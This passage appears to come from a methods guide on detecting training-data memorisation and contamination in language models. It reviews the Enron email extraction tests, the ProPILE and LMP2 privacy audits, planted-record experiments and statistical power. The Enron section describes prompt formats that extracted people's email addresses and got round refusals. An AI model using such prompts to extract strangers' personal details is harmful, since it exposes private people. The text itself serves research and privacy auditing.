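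In one version of the test, the prompt was the text just before the address in the original email. GPT-3.5 gave the right address for up to 5.23% of the pairs and GPT-4 for up to 3.97%.

In the other version, the prompt gave the person's name in one of four formats, such as "the email address of Marta Quill is" or "name: Marta Quill, email:". Wang and colleagues tried this with no examples and with one or five true pairs for other people. In half the runs they also gave away the domain, the part after the @, by choosing examples from the target's own domain or, when there were no examples, by adding a sentence that contained it. This table shows the share of complete addresses each model got right with its best format:

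| Example pairs | GPT-3.5, domain given | GPT-4, domain given | GPT-3.5, domain not given | GPT-4, domain not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.01% | 21.28% | 0.09% | 0.15% |
| One | 30.85% | 32.71% | 0.21% | 0.27% |
| Five | 44.47% | 48.19% | 0.52% | 0.43% |

Example addresses from the same domain as the target reveal the address format as well as the domain. Suppose the prompt shows that Ana Reyes is areyes@kestrelpower.com and Paul Lund is plund@kestrelpower.com, then asks for Tom Birch's address. The obvious guess is tbirch@kestrelpower.com, whether or not that address appeared in the model's training data. Leaving out Enron's own addresses removed one such pattern, but the examples introduced others.

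When given five example addresses from other domains, GPT-4 got the part before the @ right for up to 22% of people, but almost never got the domain right. Many addresses are just an initial and a surname, so GPT-4 may have guessed some of them from the names, although Wang and colleagues treat the result as memorisation. Five examples from the right domain raised the figure to 48%, perhaps because they show how the organisation makes up its addresses. This is a simpler explanation than the one Wang and colleagues suggest, which is that the domain helps the model find the stored address.

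The test had no control set to separate these explanations. Scoring the addresses that cannot be built from the name as a separate group would have helped. Luo and colleagues later did this with their overlap measure.

A comparison with an open model doesn't show whether GPT-4 memorised the addresses either. GPT-Neo 2.7B, which trained on the Enron emails, got 37% of the addresses right with five examples and the first format, while GPT-4 got 48%. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have memorised more or may understand the prompts better. Better understanding would also help it spot the pattern in the addresses.

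The results without the domain are a better guide to recall. The highest, 0.52%, is about 17 addresses, some of which could be lucky guesses at a common provider.

Refusals may have hidden some memorised addresses. Given the domain but no examples, GPT-3.5 got 0.21% of addresses right when the prompt was "the email address of Marta Quill is" and 5.01% when it was "name: Marta Quill, email:". It tended to answer "unknown" to the first prompt, and Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it not to answer requests in that form.

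### Tests for people's own details

Also in 2023, Kim, Yun and colleagues, in *ProPILE*, presented what seems to be the first tool for people to test a model on their own details. The user enters several, such as a name, an email address and a phone number. The tool builds prompts from all but one of them and checks whether the model supplies the missing one. Kim and colleagues tried it on OPT-1.3B, an open model, using details of people who appear in its training data. They say the tool exposes a link between the details if

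```
Pr(missing detail | the other details) > Pr(missing detail)
```

A model can also satisfy this condition by guessing. An address in Leeds makes a Leeds dialling code more likely, even if the training data contained nothing about the person who lives there.

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tried to subtract such guesses. The resulting test, WikiMem, writes each fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as (Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris). It covers 243 properties from Wikidata and has more than 5,000 sentence templates, so a tester can put the same fact in several ways. The tester compares the true value with 100 values that belong to other people. The score for subject h and value v is

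```
s(h, v) =   [ NLL(h0, v) − NLL(h, v) ]
          − average over similar names h' of [ NLL(h0, v) − NLL(h', v) ]
```

NLL is the total surprisal of the sentence, and h0 is a generic subject, "this person". The first line measures how much less surprising the value becomes when the real name replaces h0. The second subtracts the same effect for lookalike names. If the sentence with "female" is 5 units less surprising for Jane Doe than for "this person", and 3 units less surprising for the lookalikes, the score is 2. The lookalikes are scrambled versions such as "Enaj Doe", which may no longer look like a woman's name, so the score probably still includes some guessing based on the name.

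Staufer applied this to open models and 200 people with Wikidata entries. With Llama 3.1 8B, the true value ranked first in 38.8% of the sentences about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known ones. If a fact counted as memorised when any one wording succeeded, the rate for well-known people would be over 80%. Staufer also included as many as four other facts about the person to make clear who the name referred to. This lowered the scores in every model, perhaps because it made more continuations plausible.

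### How the 2026 audit works

WikiMem needs the probability of a sentence that the tester supplies, but chat services give probabilities only for text that the model writes. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) therefore turned the test into a completion task and built a web tool for it, LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe). They kept 50 of the 243 properties that apply to most people and take one to three words to describe. These include eye colour, native language, phone number, medical condition and criminal convictions.

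Suppose Marta Quill enters "pharmacist" as her occupation. The tool cuts this to its first two letters and sends the model sentences such as "Marta Quill works as ph", with an instruction to return only the corrected last word. It uses up to five wordings and repeats each with 20 random two-letter fragments in place of "ph", for a maximum of 105 prompts. If the model returns "pharmacist" even when the sentence ends in "do", it probably connects that job with the name.

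The tool ranks the model's answers by

```
score(v) = 0.95 × c(v) / c_max + 0.05 × p(v)
```

Here c(v) is the number of prompts that produced the answer v, and c_max is the number that produced the most common answer. For models that return probabilities, p(v) is the average probability of v minus its probability when "Person" replaces the name. GPT-5, Grok-3 and Cohere's Command A did not return probabilities, so for them p(v) is the share of the prompts that produced v whose answer changed when "Person" replaced the name.

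The tool converts the highest scores into percentages, which it labels *association strength*. A separate *confidence* score measures how strongly the answers concentrate on a single value. In the demonstration about Harry Potter's spouse, "Ginny" has a strength of 83% and the confidence is 100%. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also gets a high confidence score.

The two-character fragments are a serious weakness because they reveal some or all of the answer. For someone with blue eyes, the tool sends "bl", which leaves few possible eye colours other than blue. Its random fragments always contain a vowel, so it sends "bl" only if the person's own answer starts with those letters. For someone who weighs 75 kg, it sends "75", which is the whole answer. Comparing each answer with the one for "Person" could correct for this, but the comparison affects only 5% of the ranking score.

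Staufer and Morehouse tested how many random fragments the method needs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the results hardly changed between 0 and 50 random fragments. But every run included the true fragments, so the test could not show how much those helped.

### Famous and invented people

Staufer and Morehouse first compared 100 famous people with 100 invented ones. They invented the names by combining first names and surnames from different countries, then used Google searches to remove any that resembled a real person's. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3, Command A and three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. OpenAI and xAI have since released newer models than those tested.

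Confidence was generally higher for the famous people than for the invented ones, though the gap was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the gap may come from the experiment's design, because invented people have no true values and so their prompts presumably contained only random fragments.

For the famous people, Staufer and Morehouse also measured precision, here the share of a model's leading answers that matched a true value:

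| Property | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Grok-3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Spouse | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Mother | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Date of birth | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Phone number | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Net worth | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Dates of birth look like the best evidence of recall. Staufer and Morehouse put the odds of guessing a full date at less than 1 in 35,000. That figure holds only if the prompt contains no part of the date. If the date begins with the day, as in the tool's demonstration, the two-digit fragment in the prompt reveals the day, and the odds rise to roughly 1 in 1,150.

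It also assumes an exact match, but the scoring accepted near matches. An answer counted as correct if its words appeared in the true value, or if a text-similarity program rated the two as close enough. The word rule ignores numbers, so dates depended on the similarity rating, which can be high even for two different dates.

The table suggests that this let wrong numbers through. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than GPT-5 on dates of birth, and Grok-3 scored higher on phone numbers than on spouses. Staufer and Morehouse report that many models kept answering "+1" when asked for a phone number. GPT-5's score of 0.85 is not a reliable measure of how many celebrities' birthdays it knows, though it surely knows many, since encyclopedias list them.

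Relatives' names are better evidence. Grok-3 scored 0.71 on mothers' names, while Ministral 8B, another open model, scored 0.02 when given the same first letters. Much of that gap probably reflects what each model has learned, though the smaller model may also be worse at completing fragments.

A model can give a confident answer about a person without knowing anything about them. Staufer and colleagues report that models fell back on default answers with high confidence, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness, most clearly for invented people. Ministral 8B was the exception and spread its answers almost evenly. Models also made confident errors about real people. On famous people's net worth, GPT-4o had an average confidence of 0.85 and a precision of 0.01.

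### Ordinary people

Next, 303 people living in 19 EU countries tried the tool on themselves with GPT-4o. Each chose three properties and judged the answers. The top answer was right 45% of the time, and accuracy reached at least 60% for 11 of the 50 properties:

| Property | Correct top answers |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 101 of 107 (94.4%) |
| Number of people killed | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Sexual orientation | 51 of 61 (83.6%) |
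| Native language | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |
| Eye colour | 39 of 54 (72.2%) |
| Hair colour | 31 of 43 (72.1%) |
| Facial hair | 10 of 14 (71.4%) |
| Awards received | 2 of 3 (66.7%) |
| Languages spoken | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |
| Country of citizenship | 18 of 29 (62.1%) |
| Place of education | 6 of 10 (60.0%) |

Two of the eleven properties can be set aside, because the number of people killed is presumably zero for nearly everyone and only three participants asked about awards. Most of the others are easy to guess, since a first name usually reveals sex and a full name often suggests nationality and language. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50.3% accuracy across all properties, compared with 28.4% for those who thought it did not.

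If recall produced most of the correct answers, results should have been better for people with rare names, because a model could tell them apart more easily. They were slightly worse, at 45.6% compared with 50.0% for people with common names.

Staufer and Morehouse reply that GPT-4o also did well on rarer traits. Its accuracy remained fairly high for participants with blue eyes and for gay and lesbian participants. A model that always guessed the most common answer would have been wrong about all of them. They call this analysis exploratory because some of the groups contained only one person.

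The reply rules out a model that always gives the most common answer. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that it does not fully rule out guesses based on names. Blue eyes, for example, are common in much of northern Europe, so a model might guess them from a name. A name is weak evidence of whether someone is gay, but the fragment may have helped the model there, since the tool sends "ga" for a participant who enters "gay".

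The fragments may have had less influence than this suggests. Anyone who entered their height in centimetres supplied two of the three digits, yet GPT-4o's top answer was wrong for all 47 people who asked. A problem with number formats could also explain these errors. An easy control would be to send each participant's fragments with the name of another participant of the same sex and nationality. If "blue" still came first, the answer could not depend on anything the model had learned about the original participant.

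Participants also said whether each detail was online. Accuracy was 60.8% for details they had seen or put there and 32.2% for the rest, which Staufer and Morehouse take as a sign that inference does not fully explain the results. But the details people put online are often easy to guess, such as their sex, which 93 of 107 participants said they had seen or put online. Occupation is a better test because it is harder to guess. Although 25 of 30 participants had seen or put theirs online, GPT-4o got only two right.

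It also got two of 45 dates of birth right. Even if the fragment revealed the day and the model chose among 40 birth years, a guess would have a 1 in 480 chance of being right, and the chance of two or more correct guesses would be about 0.4%. This could be real recall, but the completion task often shortened dates to their first part, so the participants may have confirmed only a fragment.

The audit is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o can correctly state the sex, language and eye colour of many ordinary Europeans when given their name and a two-letter hint, but weak evidence that it was trained on anything about them. Staufer and colleagues accept that the output alone cannot distinguish a memorised record from an inference or a guess. They argue that the distinction matters less to the person concerned, because a false claim can harm them whatever its source. That is a good reason to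 audit what models write about people, but it doesn't help researchers determine whether a dataset was in the training data.

### Limits on testing other people's records

Such a test discloses personal data even if the model recalls nothing. LMP2 keeps participants' full answers in their browsers, but it sends their names and the fragments to the model's provider. Staufer and Morehouse state that their method does not protect people from the provider. ProPILE sends whole details, because its prompts contain all of them except the one the model is asked to supply. In the Enron test, each five-example prompt gave OpenAI the names and email addresses of five people who had not agreed to take part.

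People can accept this risk for their own data but not for anyone else's. Kim and colleagues built ProPILE around people's rightful access to their own details, and LMP2's users must agree not to look up others, though a user could still type in a neighbour's name. A stalker could use the same prompts, so a researcher who publishes the most successful ones is also showing people how to extract someone else's personal details.

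False answers can also do harm. Some of the audit's sentences state that a named person "is convicted of" a crime or "has murdered" a number of people, and the model fills in the crime or the number. A researcher who ran these on strangers would collect invented accusations against real people. It is safer to leave such properties out, delete the raw answers after scoring and publish only totals.

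Testing only volunteers limits what the audit can show, because they avoid the sensitive questions. In a separate survey of 155 people, phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions caused the most concern. Yet fewer than 3% of LMP2's users chose to test their phone number or a medical condition, so the audit provides very little evidence about either.

With the review dataset, the researcher can avoid most of these problems by asking about user IDs instead of names and leaving out reviews that mention health or family. If the researcher needs names, they should use those of people who have agreed to the check. They should also make sure that the provider does not train on the prompts, since that could put the records into the next model's training data.

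## What it means when the model recalls nothing

Suppose the researcher asks a closed model about 100 randomly chosen users from the review dataset, and none of the answers matches the record. A model that had trained on all 10,000 users could still give this result if the prompt failed to bring out any of those 100 records. The more often that would happen, the weaker the misses are as evidence that the model never trained on the dataset.

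### What 100 misses rule out

Suppose the prompt would bring out a fraction p of the dataset's records. If the researcher picks n users at random, the probability that every answer is a miss is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 100 users it gives about 3%, or 2.95% without the approximation, so the prompt could still bring out about 295 of the 10,000 users. Getting the bound down to 0.1%, or ten users, takes about 3,000 questions. (Nobody would ask about the same user twice, and 3,000 is a large share of this dataset, so about 2,600 would actually be enough.)

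The bound holds only if the researcher picks the users at random. If they are the 100 most active reviewers, the result is weak evidence about everyone else. The bound also applies only to the prompt, model version and settings the researcher used.

Whether 3% is a low bound depends on how much models usually memorise. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) mentions estimates between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, but notes that these are averages for particular models, datasets and procedures. If the prompt could extract 10% of the reviews, 100 questions would almost certainly produce at least one hit. If it could extract only 0.1%, as in the earlier Yelp example, all 100 would usually miss.

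### From misses to the probability of exposure

The *detection power* of a check is the probability that it would find recall if the dataset had been in the training data. Bayes' rule combines it with how likely exposure seemed beforehand:

```
P(exposed | no hits) =        P(exposed) × (1 − power)
                       ─────────────────────────────────────────
                       P(exposed) × (1 − power) + P(not exposed)
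```

The formula assumes that a model without exposure never gets a hit, which is reasonable if a hit requires reproducing the whole review. For a researcher who starts at even odds, it reduces to (1 − power) / (2 − power). If the power is 10%, finding nothing lowers the probability of exposure from 50% to 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%. If the power is 90%, the probability falls to 0.1 / 1.1, or 9%.

For the review dataset, the power depends on how many of the 10,000 users an exposed model would recall under this prompt:

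| Users an exposed model would recall | Power of 100 questions | Probability of exposure after no hits | Power of 3,000 questions | Probability of exposure after no hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 49.7% | 30% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 47% | 97% | 3% |
| 100 | 64% | 27% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 230 | 90% | 9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If the prompt can't bring out any records, asking more questions doesn't help.

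The researcher usually doesn't know which row applies. Someone who considers 10% and 90% power equally plausible should use the average, 50%, which gives a 33% probability of exposure after no hits.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) write in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that failure to extract a text is not evidence that it was absent from the training data. Strictly, misses are some evidence of absence whenever the test's power is above zero, but nobody can say how much without knowing the power.

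Their own test limits false alarms without limiting misses. It compares the score of each suspected training text with the scores of N similar texts that the model cannot have seen:

```
p-value = (1 + number of unseen texts scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)
```

With 99 unseen texts, a suspected text must beat all of them to get a p-value of 0.01. If the unseen texts are a fair match, a text from outside the training data will do this at most 1% of the time. The test could still miss most memorised texts, and Cooper and colleagues say that failing it is not evidence against memorisation.

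### Prompts that fail to reach a stored record

In their June 2026 study, Barmina and colleagues measured how far the type of prompt affects what comes out. For each kind of prompt, they ran 1,000 prompts and sampled ten continuations of each. This table shows how often the output contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, with ranges covering four combinations of model and corpus:

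| What the model received | Share of continuations | Share of prompts, in at least one of ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% | 3.3% to 7.2% |
| An unseen sentence from a similar source | 1.4% to 2.8% | 10.7% to 16.2% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% | 21.1% to 35.9% |
| No text at all | 1.9% to 41.4% | not applicable |

Document openings produced long matches at least ten times as often as everyday sentences. The 1.9% figure came from a model whose most recent training was largely in Danish. Without a prompt, it mostly wrote Danish, so its output rarely matched the English corpus. Prompting it with one common English word raised the figure to 6.5%.

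When document openings were used as prompts and each was sampled ten times, 21% to 36% of them produced a long match. If the tries had been independent, 61% to 77% would have. Some prompts evidently work much better than others, so a researcher with a fixed budget may learn more from trying new prompts than from repeating an old one.

These rates also overstate the chance of finding a particular record. When prompted with the opening of a document, the models reproduced its next 50 tokens only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time, and most of the long matches came from other documents. Barmina and colleagues warn that a low score does not show that a given document is safe. They tested only base models, so the figures may not apply to chat models.

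The automatic prompt search on MovieLens raised a small model's film recall from about 2% to 18%, which is further evidence that a poor result may be due to the prompt.

A wrong identifier can be worse than a poor prompt. If the researcher asks about users who have been renumbered, 10,000 misses would be no more informative than 100. Even the right identifier may fail to prompt recall if it is a random string.

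Models can also fail to state facts they seem to have stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or who someone's spouse was, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the classifier ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions. Some of these results may be luck, particularly where the model had given few different wrong answers. But at least some of the facts were probably stored in a form that sampling almost never brings out.

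Longer passages can be even harder to sample. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 70B gave to 50-token passages from books with those it gave to passages from books it could not have seen. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was above a threshold, which ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21 depending on the book. A passage with a probability of 10^−20 would count as memorised, but at a billion samples a second it would take about 3,000 years, on average, to appear. They could detect such passages because they could read the model's probabilities, which testers of a closed model usually can't do.

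### Refusals, filters and altered wording

A model may also decline to give an answer it could have produced. This is probably why GPT-3.5 gave far fewer Enron addresses when the prompt was an ordinary phrase than when it looked like a form to fill in.

A model may refuse to answer because it lacks the information. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for the closing value of the S&P 500, a US share index. GPT-4o answered for all 8,488 trading days before its training data ended in October 2023. It gave no usable answer for 62 of the 354 days after that, so in this test, at least, refusals were a sign that it lacked the values. However, a researcher who gets 90 replies of "Unknown" cannot tell from the replies alone whether the model is withholding the records or lacks them.

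Some products also filter the model's output. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, found that Copilot could still produce memorised code in a slightly different form with this option on. They also built a filter that stops a model from copying exact sequences from its training data. The models then wrote near-copies, with misspellings, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and", which an exact-match score would count as misses.

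Near-copies are common even without a filter. Ippolito and colleagues measured up to twice as much memorisation when they counted near-copies as well as exact ones. They caution that their similarity threshold may count too many texts or too few. For the review dataset, a looser match makes sense for the review text but not for the rest of the line, because even unrelated lines look similar.

Production models have also output training text when prompted in unusual ways, according to research cited by Barmina and colleagues. A model that reproduces none of a dataset in response to ordinary questions may therefore still have memorised it.

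### What planted records reveal

To measure how often a check misses, a researcher needs a model whose training data is known. Wei and colleagues built the Hubble models for this kind of research. They trained open models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of model and corpus size, they trained one version on the web text alone and another with planted text added. The planted text included book passages, test questions, chats, court cases and biographies of invented people. They chose at random how many times each item would appear, from 0 to 256, and removed documents that matched the planted text to keep these counts accurate.

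Repetition made a very large difference. Wei and colleagues ran four membership inference tests, which use a model's probabilities to distinguish training texts from other texts. This table gives the highest AUC from the four tests on the invented biographies, for the models trained on 500 billion tokens. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Copies in the training data | 1-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
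|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 0.565 | 0.686 |
| 16 | 0.715 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For biographies that appeared once, even tests that used the model's probabilities did little better than guessing. Someone who can read only the text output would presumably do worse.

The larger corpus reduced memorisation on nearly all the tasks. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as Hubble's larger corpus, which would dilute a single copy of a review file much further. But today's closed models are also much bigger than Hubble's, which would increase memorisation, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

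Memorisation also depends on when in training the model saw the text. When Wei and colleagues planted the text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorisation of it. When they planted it only in the last quarter, the model showed more memorisation than a model that had seen the text throughout training. Outsiders don't know when a closed model saw a particular file.

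The results for identifiers are the most relevant to the review dataset. Each invented biography gave details such as a name, nationality and birthplace, and ended with a long random ID. For biographies with many copies, the models could write out the ID when the prompt contained the whole biography up to that point. They could also pick it from a list of candidates. But given only the person's name, they produced a generic statement instead of the ID. Someone who had tried only the name would have concluded that the models had not memorised the IDs.

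The chats had randomly generated usernames. In one, "FloodBassoon371" talks about dancing and says that country music is awful. The dataset also includes a personality description for each speaker, in this case an amazing dancer who can't stand country music. Wei and colleagues left these descriptions out of the training data. When a model had to choose the right description for a username from ten options, it did about as well as guessing. When it had to choose the right username for a description, the best result was 34%, against 10% for guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus achieved this on chats that appeared 64 times.

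The researcher originally planned to ask the model about each user ID. Similar questions failed in Hubble, even though the models had memorised the chats themselves. Giving the model the first half of a review and asking for the rest would be a better test.

A model's answers to test questions it has seen can depend on the questions' format and wording. Wei and colleagues planted some questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, in training data in multiple-choice form. When they tested the models on the same questions in fill-in-the-blank form, accuracy fell as the number of planted copies rose. In a separate experiment, they planted only paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and the models scored no better than chance on the originals. If a closed model learned about a dataset from rewritten text, a prompt with the original wording might not reveal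 this.

### Estimating the power of a check

A dataset's owner could estimate the recall rate by planting invented reviewers before releasing the data. Suppose the owner adds 200, and a model known to have trained on that release recalls four of them under the researcher's prompt. That is a recall rate of 2%, so a check of 100 real users would have a power of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The estimate is rough, because four hits out of 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%, and so with a power from roughly 42% to 99%.

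This works only if someone knows that the model trained on the release. If a closed model recalls none of the planted reviewers, the owner still can't tell whether it never trained on the release or trained on it without memorising it.

Outsiders can train an open model on a large corpus that includes the dataset, then run the same prompts. But the result may not carry over to a closed model with a different size, corpus and chat training. They can also use the same kinds of prompts to ask the closed model about other public datasets it is known to recall. This shows that the prompts can work on that model, but it probably overestimates their power to detect memorisation, because the datasets a model is known to recall tend to be the most widely copied ones.

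An estimate of memorisation applies only to the probe that produced it. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) describes three cases in which measures of memorisation disagreed about the same planted strings. In one case, a measure that averaged surprisal over a 20-token window suggested a change in memorisation, but almost all of the change was in the text around the secret, and the model's recall of the secret did not change. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which the average stayed flat while wider windows or exact recall showed a change.

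Wei and colleagues saw a similar disagreement with planted Wikipedia passages. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, memorisation was significant from four copies when measured by surprisal, but only from 16 when measured by exact reproduction. A researcher who estimates power using surprisal but asks the closed model for exact text will therefore overestimate the test's power.

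### Measured memorisation as a lower bound

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that any memorisation test gives only a lower bound on what a model has stored, because each prompt may bring out a different part and another prompt can only add to the total. They write that "positive evidence is conclusive, but negative evidence is not." The claim about positive evidence is a little too strong, since a correct answer can be a guess or come from a source other than the dataset.

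Their tests on economic data give good positive evidence. They asked GPT-4o for monthly US unemployment rates from 1990 onwards. Its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before the model's cut-off and 0.26 points for months after it. For daily values of the S&P 500, the average error rose from 0.61% before the cut-off to 16.87% after it.

They illustrate the lower bound with individual share prices. When they asked GPT-4o for Apple's month-end price without context, its average error for months before the cut-off was 36.44%. When they added the previous two months' prices to the prompt, the error fell to 5.89%. A researcher who had tried only the first prompt would have thought that GPT-4o had memorised Apple's prices poorly.

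That drop is weaker evidence of hidden memory than it looks, because recent prices also make guessing easier. After the cut-off, when GPT-4o had nothing to recall, the same context reduced the error from 15.46% to 4.12%. The direction of the price change is a better test, because it is hard to guess from two earlier prices. Before the cut-off, GPT-4o got the direction of Apple's price right 72.6% of the time without context and 83.9% with it. After the cut-off, it was right 55.6% of the time with context, though over only about ten months. So the extra prices probably did help GPT-4o recall somewhat more.

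A simpler explanation for GPT-4o's poor results without context may be that it gave prices adjusted for later share splits, while the researchers compared them with unadjusted ones. This would explain why its answers for Apple were nearly all too low, by 35% on average. For Meta, which did not split its shares during the period, the error without context was just 0.37%. Meta also has a much shorter price history, so this isn't conclusive. But if this explanation is right, many of the apparent misses were correct prices from a different version of the data, much as a model might give a user's ID from an older release of the Amazon reviews.

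### A well-worded null result

In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) show how to report a check that finds nothing. They tested GPT-4 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and checked whether it had memorised them.

They split each question in half, gave GPT-4 the first half at temperature 0 and had it generate text as long as the second half. They then calculated how similar the two were:

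```
similarity = 1 − (Levenshtein distance / maximum possible distance)
```

A similarity of at least 0.95 counts as a near-exact match, and the result for a dataset is the share of questions with such a match. (The paper's pseudocode returns the average similarity of the matches instead, which looks like a slip.)

GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension dataset, with 99% overlap 17% of the time. On the medical questions, its overlap never reached 50%. Nori and colleagues describe their method as having "high precision but unknown recall", where recall means the share of memorised items that the method finds. They stress that GPT-4 may still have seen the questions, even though they found no evidence of it.

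The SQuAD result shows that the method could find memorised text in GPT-4, so a refusal or an output filter was not blocking everything. If GPT-4 had memorised the medical questions as thoroughly as SQuAD, the chance of finding no match among the 376 questions of the sample exam would have been about 1 in 10^30. But SQuAD is widely copied on the web, while the medical questions could have been in the training data once or twice, and nobody knows how often the method would detect text that rare.

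Nori and colleagues also say that the official questions were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data, partly because they were behind a paywall. This outside evidence is convincing for the 2,173 self-assessment questions, which the researchers had to buy. It is much less convincing for the sample exam, because the paper's appendix lists its source as PDF files on the exam's public website.

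## What would be needed to claim that no leakage occurred

A failed lookup is not enough to show that no leakage occurred. In an evaluation, "no leakage" means that the model never trained on the test data or, in a weaker version, that any such training did not affect the results. In a privacy assessment, it means that nobody can get people's data out of the model. For the medical questions that Nori and colleagues had to buy, the paywall was better evidence against leakage than GPT-4's failure to complete them.

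### Where the data has been

The best way to support the claim that a model never trained on a dataset is to show that it could not have. For example, a model cannot have trained on a review that someone wrote after its training ended, or on one that nobody ever published or sent to the developer.

Collecting data after the model's training cut-off, or keeping it private, doesn't guarantee that none of it leaked. The researcher has to trust the developer's stated cut-off date, and a review written after that date may repeat an older one or quote the shop's product description. Private data can leak if a colleague pastes it into a chat service that trains on its users' prompts.

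*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for shopping assistants, uses data of this kind, drawn from 5,648 shopping sessions logged by a content platform that also sells products. The users' histories came from the platform's internal logs, but the product descriptions were public, so a model may have been trained on the descriptions even if it was never trained on the histories. The researchers plan to release the benchmark after a privacy review, and models trained after the release will not have the same protection. A claim of no exposure therefore needs to specify a model version and a date.

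Without such a reason, testing the model cannot prove that it was never exposed to the dataset. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of someone hiding an encrypted copy of a dataset in a model's weights. Even a tester who could read the weights would find the copy nearly impossible to detect. Accidental contamination is easier to find, but every test for it misses some cases.

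### Membership inference

Membership inference gives each text a score, usually based on the probability the model assigns to it, and treats texts above some threshold as training data. It can detect traces of a text even when the model can't reproduce it. The hard part of interpreting the scores is estimating how often texts outside the training data also pass the threshold (the false positive rate).

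Suppose the researcher compares reviews in the dataset with new ones written after the model's cut-off. If half of the new reviews mention products launched since then, flagging the reviews that mention them would give an AUC of 0.75 without using the model. A membership test with the same AUC on these reviews would therefore be no evidence of exposure. The researcher can check for this problem by training a classifier on the text alone and measuring how well it separates the two groups.

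Differences in style cause the same problem. Almost any model assigns a high probability to "Great product, works well", so a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of long, unusual reviews might wrongly flag a far larger share of short ones. The unseen texts therefore need to match the dataset in length and style as well as date and topic, and outsiders rarely have such texts.

The signal can be very weak even when the texts are well matched. The best AUC was only 0.571 for the invented biographies that Wei and colleagues inserted once into the larger Hubble corpus.

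An AUC of 0.571 is of almost no use for judging a single review, but it could be very useful for judging a dataset. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the group averages differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With 1,000 reviews in each group, that gap would be nearly six standard errors, which is overwhelming evidence. At 0.509, the figure for the smaller Hubble model, the same comparison would have only about a one in six chance of being significant at the usual 5% level. How much a null result means therefore depends on the strength of the signal, which outsiders don't know for a closed model.

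The main improvement since then has been better controls. The natural identifiers that Rossi and colleagues used in 2026 solve the false positive problem for datasets that contain them, but the test still needs probabilities that outsiders usually can't get from a closed model.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

Oren and colleagues created well-matched controls another way, by shuffling the order of the dataset's own entries. If the order carries no information, a model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one, while a model that has memorised part of the file should assign the published order a higher probability.

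In the simplest version, the tester shuffles the dataset m times and calculates

```
p = (1 + number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one) / (m + 1)
```

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, so very strong evidence would require an enormous number of shuffles. The model must also prefer the published order to nearly all of the others. Oren and colleagues therefore designed a second version, which cuts the dataset into consecutive pieces and shuffles only within each piece. For piece i, the score is

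```
s_i = log P(piece i in published order) − average log P(piece i shuffled)
```

A t-test then checks whether the average score is above zero. Suppose five pieces score 2, 3, 1, 4 and 0. The average is 2 and the p-value is about 0.024. With 50 pieces and a similar pattern, the p-value would be far below one in a billion.

To check the test, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They mixed in ten benchmark test sets, mostly cut to around 1,000 examples, and included between 1 and 100 copies of each. The test gave p-values near zero for test sets with ten or more copies, and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. On four public models, the researchers found little evidence of pervasive contamination. That cautious wording is right, because a model could have trained on one copy of each benchmark without the test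 detecting it.

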